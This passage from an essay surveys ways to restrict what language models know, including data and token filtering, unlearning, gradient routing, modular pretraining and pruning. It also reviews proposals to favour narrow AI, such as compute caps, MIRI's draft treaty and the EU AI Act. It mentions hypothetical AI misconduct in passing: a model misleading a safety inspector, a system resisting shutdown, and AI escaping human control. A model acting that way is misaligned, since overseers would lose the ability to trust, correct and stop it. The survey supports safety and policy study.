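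Scoping also does little to prevent the danger that worried Yudkowsky. These methods check whether a request is on topic, but they don't control which knowledge the model uses to answer it. A request for a cheaper bridge is on topic even if the model's solution is to mislead the safety inspector. To prevent that by restricting knowledge, a developer would have to remove what the model knows about people or never teach the model about them.

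## Experiments in removing or withholding knowledge

A developer who wants a model to lack some knowledge can leave it out of the training data or try to remove it afterwards. Most research on both approaches uses block-lists, which remove one hazardous field, such as virology, while the early safety proposals called for an allow-list, which would keep only one field, such as engineering. Research probably favors block-lists because companies want to sell a general assistant with a few dangerous subjects missing. Block-list experiments are still relevant to allow-lists because they test whether anyone can separate one body of knowledge from another.

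### Leaving a field out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering a model's training data to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. The filter kept training documents with fewer than two of these terms, which were more than 90% of the total, and flagged the rest. A small classifier could then select which flagged documents to discard. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

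O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing at random, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

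However, the unfiltered model's knowledge was also limited. O'Brien and colleagues had trained it only until it answered half of the original hazardous-biology questions correctly, and they spent the rest of their budget on the filtering experiments. They also tried adding false information about hazardous biology to the training data, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

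Discarding whole documents wastes useful text. An article about growing vegetables indoors may contain a single sentence about food poisoning, and a filter that removes medical documents must keep or discard the whole article. Keeping it could still teach the model some medicine, because models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

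In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked each token as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

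The placeholder version had the larger effect. The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When the researchers discarded whole documents instead, the model matched one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one generated text calling bone cysts "a type of bacteria". They were slightly worse than the unfiltered model at biology but about as good at other subjects.

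The small loss in biology occurred where it borders the removed subject. A classifier for medicine might also flag a sentence about sway and nausea in a bridge engineer's report, but token filtering would keep the rest of the report.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that knows no medicine can learn to decline medical questions. After the same training in refusal, the placeholder model declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The researchers think it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, a model trained on a single field might also learn fairly easily to decline questions outside it, though they did not test this. The model trained on data from which they had removed whole documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

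### Unlearning and removable parts

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a company that wants to remove a different field has to pay for another pretraining run. Unlearning is much cheaper because it starts from a finished model. In a widely used method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the developer trains the model further to push its internal representations of text from the unwanted field towards a random direction, while keeping its representations of ordinary text as they were. The model then processes text from the unwanted field badly, much as it would after the circuit-breaker training described earlier.

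Rathi and Radford argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, because the model isn't organised in a way that lets anyone cut the ability out cleanly. Further training can restore some removed abilities, more easily after unlearning than after filtering. Users can also sometimes supply missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this by keeping hazardous material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only when working for trusted users.

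Gradient routing is meant to confine chosen knowledge to one part of a model so that it can be removed by deleting that part. In ordinary training, any text can change any of the model's parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control which text changes which parameters. In one experiment, the researchers added neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories. When a story mentioned forests or trees, they made selected words in it change mainly the added neurons. After training, they deleted those neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. The finished model was worse at stories about forests and trees.

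Deleting part of the network works better than filtering when labels are incomplete, though it seems more roundabout. Cloud and colleagues trained another model so that the word "California" affected one number in its internal state. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although nobody had labelled those words. Related knowledge seems to collect in the same place, an effect the researchers call absorption. Filtering has no such effect, because any hazardous document the filter misses trains the whole model.

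Labels for hazardous text are often poor. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that a classifier from "Deep Ignorance" could catch 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged at that setting were hazardous. They developed a stricter form of gradient routing and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia. They reserved some parameters in each layer for biology. Biology articles could change only those parameters, while uncertain articles could change all of them. When the model trained on articles that were clearly about something else, the reserved parameters were switched off. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

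Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters. One discarded only biology articles, and the other also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did, at any given level of performance on other subjects. It also slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several fields at once. Their main model had 800 million parameters, and they also trained versions with 50 million to 5 billion. The main model consisted of a general core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. After training, an operator can switch each module on or off. A single training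 run provides 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. Switching off a module gave results close to those of a model that had never been trained on that field.

Roland and colleagues also tested the method with only half the training data labeled. Their method left the model predicting text from a removed field as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of a full training run, compared with 85% for filtering.

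Even 60% sounds high for a field the researchers tried to remove. They suggest that a small model predicts the text of a virology paper mostly from its general knowledge of English, which it keeps. Larger models rely more on knowledge of virology itself, so removing the field affects them more.

OpenAI and Anthropic already control access by relaxing safeguards for vetted users. A company could also do this with such modules, giving vetted laboratories a model with virology knowledge and everyone else one that mostly lacks it. But Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether the separation survives the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. They also warn that some fields may overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly.

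The same design could support an allow-list if every field had its own module and only the engineering one were switched on. But about 99% of the text in the main experiment belonged to the core, which is always on and covers most subjects. An older design, DEMix, gives each field its own module with no shared core. Roland and colleagues found that it did poorly when some fields had much less text than others, because each module had to learn the basics of language from its own text. An engineering model would therefore probably need some shared core, and these experiments do not show how small it could be.

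### Keeping one field and deleting the rest

Michaud and colleagues, whose parity experiment showed how simple tasks can help a network learn a harder one, also tested allow-lists by trying to keep only one skill in networks that had learned several. In one experiment, they trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. The networks could often still do some of the other family's tasks, because the two families shared neurons. How much of this ability remained varied between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

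The researchers had more success when they first trained the network on the wanted task with a penalty on the total strength of each neuron's connections. The penalty pushes all of a neuron's connections towards zero unless the task needs that neuron. They could then delete more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and the unwanted family disappeared.

For their test on a language model, they used Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and wanted to keep its ability to predict Python code. They estimated how much removing each part would change the model's predictions, deleted the parts that mattered least, and trained the rest on Python to repair the damage. They compared this pruning with training a new small model from scratch on Python and with distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate a larger Llama model.

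For a model of a given size, pruning needed much less training data than either alternative to reach the same accuracy. However, the comparison leaves out the data Meta used to pretrain Llama. It shows that pruning is an efficient way to make a small Python model from an existing general one, but gives no reason to think that a developer could skip the general model.

Deleting randomly chosen parts also worked about as well as deleting the least important ones, after a moderate amount of repair training. The method therefore doesn't seem to have found a separate set of "Python" neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python, so nobody knows how much knowledge of medicine or Roman history remained. This matters a great deal to someone who wants a model with no knowledge beyond Python, though hardly at all to a company that wants a cheaper coding tool. The researchers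 acknowledge this gap and say that a more sophisticated way of choosing which parts to delete might work better.

*Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did test other fields, on a much larger model. It used DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design, which has 256 small sub-networks, or experts, in each layer. The researchers gave the model 25 examples from one field, recorded which experts contributed most, and kept the top 128 in each layer, with no further training to repair the model. They wanted to save memory. The pruned model fitted on one server instead of two and produced text about three times as fast for the same amount of hardware.

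The table shows the scores of the full model and of three pruned versions.

| Test | Full model | Pruned for mathematics | Pruned for coding | Pruned for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1 | 79.2 | 38.0 | 64.6 |
| Programming | 63.3 | 46.1 | 61.1 | 53.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 70.9 | 46.9 | 39.9 | 70.1 |
| US medical licensing questions | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 75.9 |
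| Finance | 82.1 | 58.2 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Operating a computer | 40.5 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 4.2 |

Each version kept nearly all of its skill in the chosen field and much of its skill in the others. The coding version still answered about 40% of the science questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. The science version kept most of the full model's medical score, presumably because the subjects overlap. Only the ability to operate a computer nearly disappeared, and the coding version lost less of it.

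The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the pruned models lost knowledge. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning a reasoning model damages its ability to write long answers. A model that retained its medical knowledge but whose reasoning broke down partway through an answer would also do badly on the exam.

In DeepSeek-R1, the choice of parts to delete made a large difference. The pruned models averaged 66.6 over eight tests when the researchers chose which experts to keep for each field, but only 17.4 when they kept a random half. The Llama result may differ because Michaud and colleagues retrained their models after pruning, which could have hidden the damage from a bad choice. It may also differ because a mixture-of-experts model already sends different kinds of text to different experts. Skills may also be easier to locate in some components than in others. *Compressed Sensing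 for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting particular attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, removes certain abilities.

Dong and colleagues also tried a block-list, removing the experts that ranked in the top 128 for mathematics but not for coding or science. The mathematics score fell only from 77.1 to 67.3, and the other two scores hardly changed. Similar experiments on coding and science also left most of the targeted skill intact. DeepSeek-R1 therefore has experts that specialise by subject, but most of its skill in any one subject seems to depend on experts that other subjects also use.

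These results bear on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Ngo over whether different abilities rely on the same mechanisms. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if a general model is a large collection of separate mechanisms, a developer should be able to move the useful ones into a competent specialist. If its intelligence comes mainly from one general algorithm, a narrow system may be unable to match a general one. DeepSeek-R1 seems to fall between the two, which would explain why pruning narrows its abilities without eliminating its knowledge of other subjects.

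Distillation might separate knowledge more cleanly, because it trains a new network that starts with none. Drexler's 2015 plan similarly relied on rebuilding an AI to leave unwanted knowledge behind. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, who applied unlearning to a model and then trained a new one to imitate it. The new model could match one trained only on harmless data. But the study used models of at most 500 million parameters, and its method was another block-list because it removed selected knowledge.

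### Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to build an allow-list model is to train it only on a limited library. Several groups have recently done this with libraries limited by date. Historians want models that write and reason like people of an earlier period, and economists want to test forecasts with a model whose training data predates the outcomes. These "vintage" models cover many subjects, since old libraries include law, cookery and politics as well as engineering, but they show what happens when developers try to control all of a model's training data.

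In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a comparison model with the same design on text from the web, using the same amount of computing power.

The old-text model, talkie, scored lower than its twin on average, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from errors in the scanned text. In a separate experiment, models learned only 30% as efficiently from standard machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones. A developer can evidently exclude most modern text and still get a model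 that handles language well.

The amount of training text also seems to matter. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from digitised books in Harvard's library. They had so little text that they trained on it more than two and a half times. On a set of relatively easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3%, talkie 55.8%, and the modern Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than either, 77.4%. Some of the difference reflects changes in science since 1913. But there would presumably be much less text on bridge engineering alone, and a developer restricted to it would have to repeat the text many times or add material from other subjects.

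In October 2026, *Wieszcz-XIX* presented models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* presented a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. In finance, researchers have trained families of models with a different cutoff for each year.

A cutoff date is one of the simplest rules for withholding knowledge, but it proved hard to enforce. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to find documents with later material, but talkie still contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Some documents are misdated, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. A library of engineering texts would have similar problems, since a textbook on bridges may include a chapter on the politics of building them. Drexler's knowledge metering would require someone to find all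 such material.

Outside knowledge can also enter during fine-tuning. To train talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues had one of Anthropic's Claude models grade its answers. An earlier version of talkie began to reply in the numbered lists common on modern websites. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, taking answers for fine-tuning from historical documents and allowing only words from the source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". They still used modern models to write some of the questions and to judge quality. A bridge firm that used a general assistant to write training examples could bring in excluded subjects in the same way.

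### Inferring what nobody taught

Even if a developer controls the training data perfectly, the data might contain enough clues for a model to infer what was left out. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested a simple form of this in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and well-known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training example had named it. In other tests, models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could write out the mathematical function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

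The result is a problem for filters that look for explicit statements, because each distance is harmless on its own and only the combination identifies the city. Rathi and Radford mention a similar worry about the version of their method that lets the model read medical words without learning to predict them. But the model in the Paris experiment had already learned about Paris in pretraining, and identifying a familiar city from clues is easier than working out something absent from the training data.

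Old-text models allow a harder test, because their training data contains almost nothing about digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed such models several short Python programs and asked them to write new ones. In one case, they gave talkie a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it correctly wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All of talkie's correct answers were single-line programs or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the web did far better. The old-text models improved slowly with more computing power.

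*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a version of a pre-1900 model that is given evidence its physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, and has to reason about why its theories fail. It scored 0.58 on its developer's own test. But the developer had rewarded it for this kind of reasoning, and the prompts supplied the crucial evidence, so the score is little help in judging whether a model would make such discoveries unprompted.

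The filtering experiments also provide some evidence, although they were designed for another purpose. Rathi and Radford's models were trained on biology but not medicine, and they scored close to chance on medical exams. In that study and in Roland and colleagues', the gap between filtered and unfiltered models in the removed field widened as the models grew. One might expect it to shrink if larger models were rapidly getting better at reconstructing what was missing. But the largest of these models had only 5 billion parameters, and a much more capable model that could reason at length might reconstruct more.

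The excluded subject probably also matters. Many of the facts in medical exams, such as drug names, cannot be deduced, and neither can the vocabulary in Drexler's example. Yudkowsky wanted his nanotechnology system to know nothing about AI design, which depends much more on mathematics. A system good enough at mathematics to design molecular machines might work out much of AI design for itself.

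## Current proposals and laws that favour narrow systems

Early safety writers asked developers to control what a model knows. Most people who argue for narrow systems today would instead regulate what a system can do, what it is for, or how much computing power went into training it. Some of these limits are much easier to check than others.

### A limit on combining three properties

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He counts a system as highly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to. A highly general system has a wide scope, does tasks it wasn't specifically trained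 for, and can learn new ones. A highly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks.

AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which uses the same three properties, gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be autonomous and intelligent, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive.

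Aguirre's rules are stricter for systems that have more of the properties. In the table, a "safety case" is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One property | No requirement | Depends on risk and use, possibly an approved safety case |
| Two properties | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
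| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus an off-switch that nobody can remove |

These rules would still allow a system with all three properties if its developer could meet the requirements, even though Aguirre writes of closing the gates to AGI. His only outright ban depends on how much computation a model uses, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times his estimate for GPT-4, or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, until countries agreed to lift the limits.

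Aguirre would use liability to discourage companies from combining the three properties. The developer of such a system would have to pay for any harm it did, even if the developer had not been careless. Ordinary liability would apply instead if the developer showed that the system was weak, passive, narrow or reliably controllable, or that its training used far less computing power than the cap. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one that its developers specifically designed and trained for a "fixed and quite limited scope of tasks".

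A developer could claim the exception for low computing power with a credible estimate, but would need a safety case approved by a government agency or an accredited auditor to claim the exception for narrowness. Aguirre gives examples of general and narrow systems but no way to measure generality. He proposes that groups of companies develop the standards with nonprofits and government agencies, so companies would help decide how narrow a system must be to escape strict liability.

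The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) has the same tiers as Aguirre's essay, which was published a month later, but stricter requirements for the top tier. A developer would need a mathematical proof that a system with all three properties was controllable and would never resist being turned off, and nobody can yet prove this about a large language model.

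Aguirre followed his essay with a series called *A Better Path for AI* in May 2026. The announcement, which the blog Donline (2026) reposted, promises market incentives that favour controllable tools over autonomous agents, and oversight that increases with capability and risk. The show notes for the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* also mention limits on access. The announcement stresses autonomy and human control and doesn't mention how many subjects a system covers.

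### Superintelligence for one domain at a time

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants systems that far surpass people, but only in chosen fields. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he announced a team to build AI that would "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on its autonomy. He was firmer in a similarly titled article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), where he wrote that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence." He argues that people would have to contain a self-improving general system forever, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring plan for doing so. He expects a series of specialised systems to be easier to contain.

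His main example is medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. But he also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported. Such a companion probably couldn't be much narrower than ChatGPT.

"Humanist superintelligence" is one company's stated intention, and because Suleyman gives no test for whether a system is specific enough to its domain, an outsider couldn't check whether Microsoft had kept to it. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described plans for the company's own frontier models. Suleyman acknowledges that developers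 of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

### A halt with exemptions

In 2017 MIRI hoped that a careful project would build a minimal AGI. It now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead.

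Under the draft, anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission, however general the model was. For training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft would ban training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

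Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting the computing power used in training instead, which is easier to check because large training runs need expensive, specialised chips. A group of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the one above which training would be banned.

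The proposed agreement would allow exemptions for narrow systems. An international technical body could authorise training, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considered safe. The United States or China could veto the decision. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same thresholds and adds that the agreement's restrictions on research would still allow medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

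Officials can add to this list of exemptions, but the draft gives them no general test for deciding whether a system is narrow. Scher (2025) had already acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI.

The thresholds also become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without permission. This is the main reason they also want to ban research into more efficient ways of training general systems.

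### The boundary in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies however the developer sells the model. Developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

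The Act doesn't specify how much generality is significant, so the European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025. Their rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. One exception the Commission gives is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech, which meets both criteria but can do only a narrow set of tasks. Models that only play chess or only simulate the weather don't count as general-purpose either.

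Developers of narrow models avoid these duties, which gives them a small advantage. They may still have other duties, because the Act also regulates AI systems according to their use, such as screening job applicants. Aguirre considers the Act too weak because it doesn't stop anyone from developing AGI and because he expects little enforcement against American companies.

The thresholds are far apart, as the table shows. The figures for AlphaFold and GPT-4 are based on Aguirre's estimates.

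| Training computation | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | AlphaFold |
| 10²² FLOP | Inspection and approval begin in MIRI's draft |
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guideline for a general-purpose model; MIRI's limit on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk; Aguirre's reporting requirement |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's ban |

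AlphaFold is so far below every limit that it wouldn't need an exemption. A new model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would be illegal under MIRI's draft but well within Aguirre's cap.

### A coding assistant under each rule

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model on computer code, tells it to refuse all other requests, and sells it as a coding assistant.

Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants as examples of "Tool AI", capable systems that stay under human control, but they fit his own definitions poorly. The underlying model is highly general, and the best current models match experts at a lot of programming work. An assistant that only suggests code may seem to lack autonomy, but Aguirre also counts autonomy that someone could easily add, and a short program that runs each suggestion might be enough. The assistant would then have all three properties he defines,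 generality, expert-level ability and autonomy. Claude Code and Codex are clearer cases because they already work through long tasks on their own. A company could argue that its coding product is narrow, but an auditor would have to decide whether fine-tuning and refusals make up for the model's much broader pretraining.

Under MIRI's draft, the answer depends mainly on whether the general model existed before the agreement. If it did, the company could keep using it and could write a system prompt for it, because the draft doesn't count prompting as training. A modest amount of fine-tuning would also be legal. Training a new general model of GPT-4's size would be illegal without an exemption. The company probably wouldn't get one, since the agreement is meant to stop AI from automating AI research, much of which is programming.

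Under EU law, a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose when the assistant built on it refuses to discuss some topics, and the model's original developer has the legal duties that follow. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on such duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For GPT-4, that would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than a typical company would use for fine-tuning.

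Suleyman's description could include a programming assistant, since programming is a domain, but an assistant that works unsupervised for hours may have more autonomy than he wants.

### Objections and the advocates' answers

The most obvious objection to a strict limit is that people would lose the benefits general systems bring in many fields. The Future of Life Institute answers that specialised tools can provide almost all of those benefits, such as safer roads and better cancer diagnosis. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks humanity can wait until AGI is safe, and might not recover from building it too early. He also argues that today's systems have hardly been put to use.

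His answer is easier to accept because he would keep general assistants of roughly human ability. A world with only specialist systems would lose more, because people bring assistants requests that nobody planned for. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, recommends a milder rule: public agencies should prefer a narrow tool wherever a workable one exists, because its bounded task and measurable outputs make it easier to test. The paper acknowledges that often there won't be one, because the data are missing, the task is too new or development costs too much.

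Critics can also object that a narrow label may hide a general model. MAI-DxO, Suleyman's example of progress towards medical superintelligence, coordinates general language models and got its best score with OpenAI's o3. Aguirre's accounting rules partly address this by including the computation used to train the original model in a fine-tuned model's total, and that of the larger model it learned from in a distilled model's total. The EU's definition also applies to the underlying model, regardless of the product's label. But these rules can only show that a product is built on a general model, which is true of nearly every assistant sold for a single profession. Aguirre himself expects that a developer with a limited computing budget might spend half of it on general pretraining and half on a narrower set of tasks. He also notes that even self-driving cars need extensive knowledge of the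 world to be reliable enough.

Regulators who allow narrow products to be built on general models have to rely on refusals and limited connections to keep those products narrow. Prohibiting this approach would rule out most of the narrow products companies know how to make, at least until methods for removing knowledge from models improve.

Even a truly narrow system can be dangerous. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher risk tier even if it is narrow and passive. His three properties are better at identifying systems that might escape human control than systems that could help someone make a weapon. MIRI's draft has a similar weakness, since "scientific discovery" could include research on dangerous viruses, and officials would have to notice the danger when considering an exemption. In the EU, only general-purpose models can fall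 into the systemic-risk category, so a model that only designs viruses could avoid the duties that come with it.
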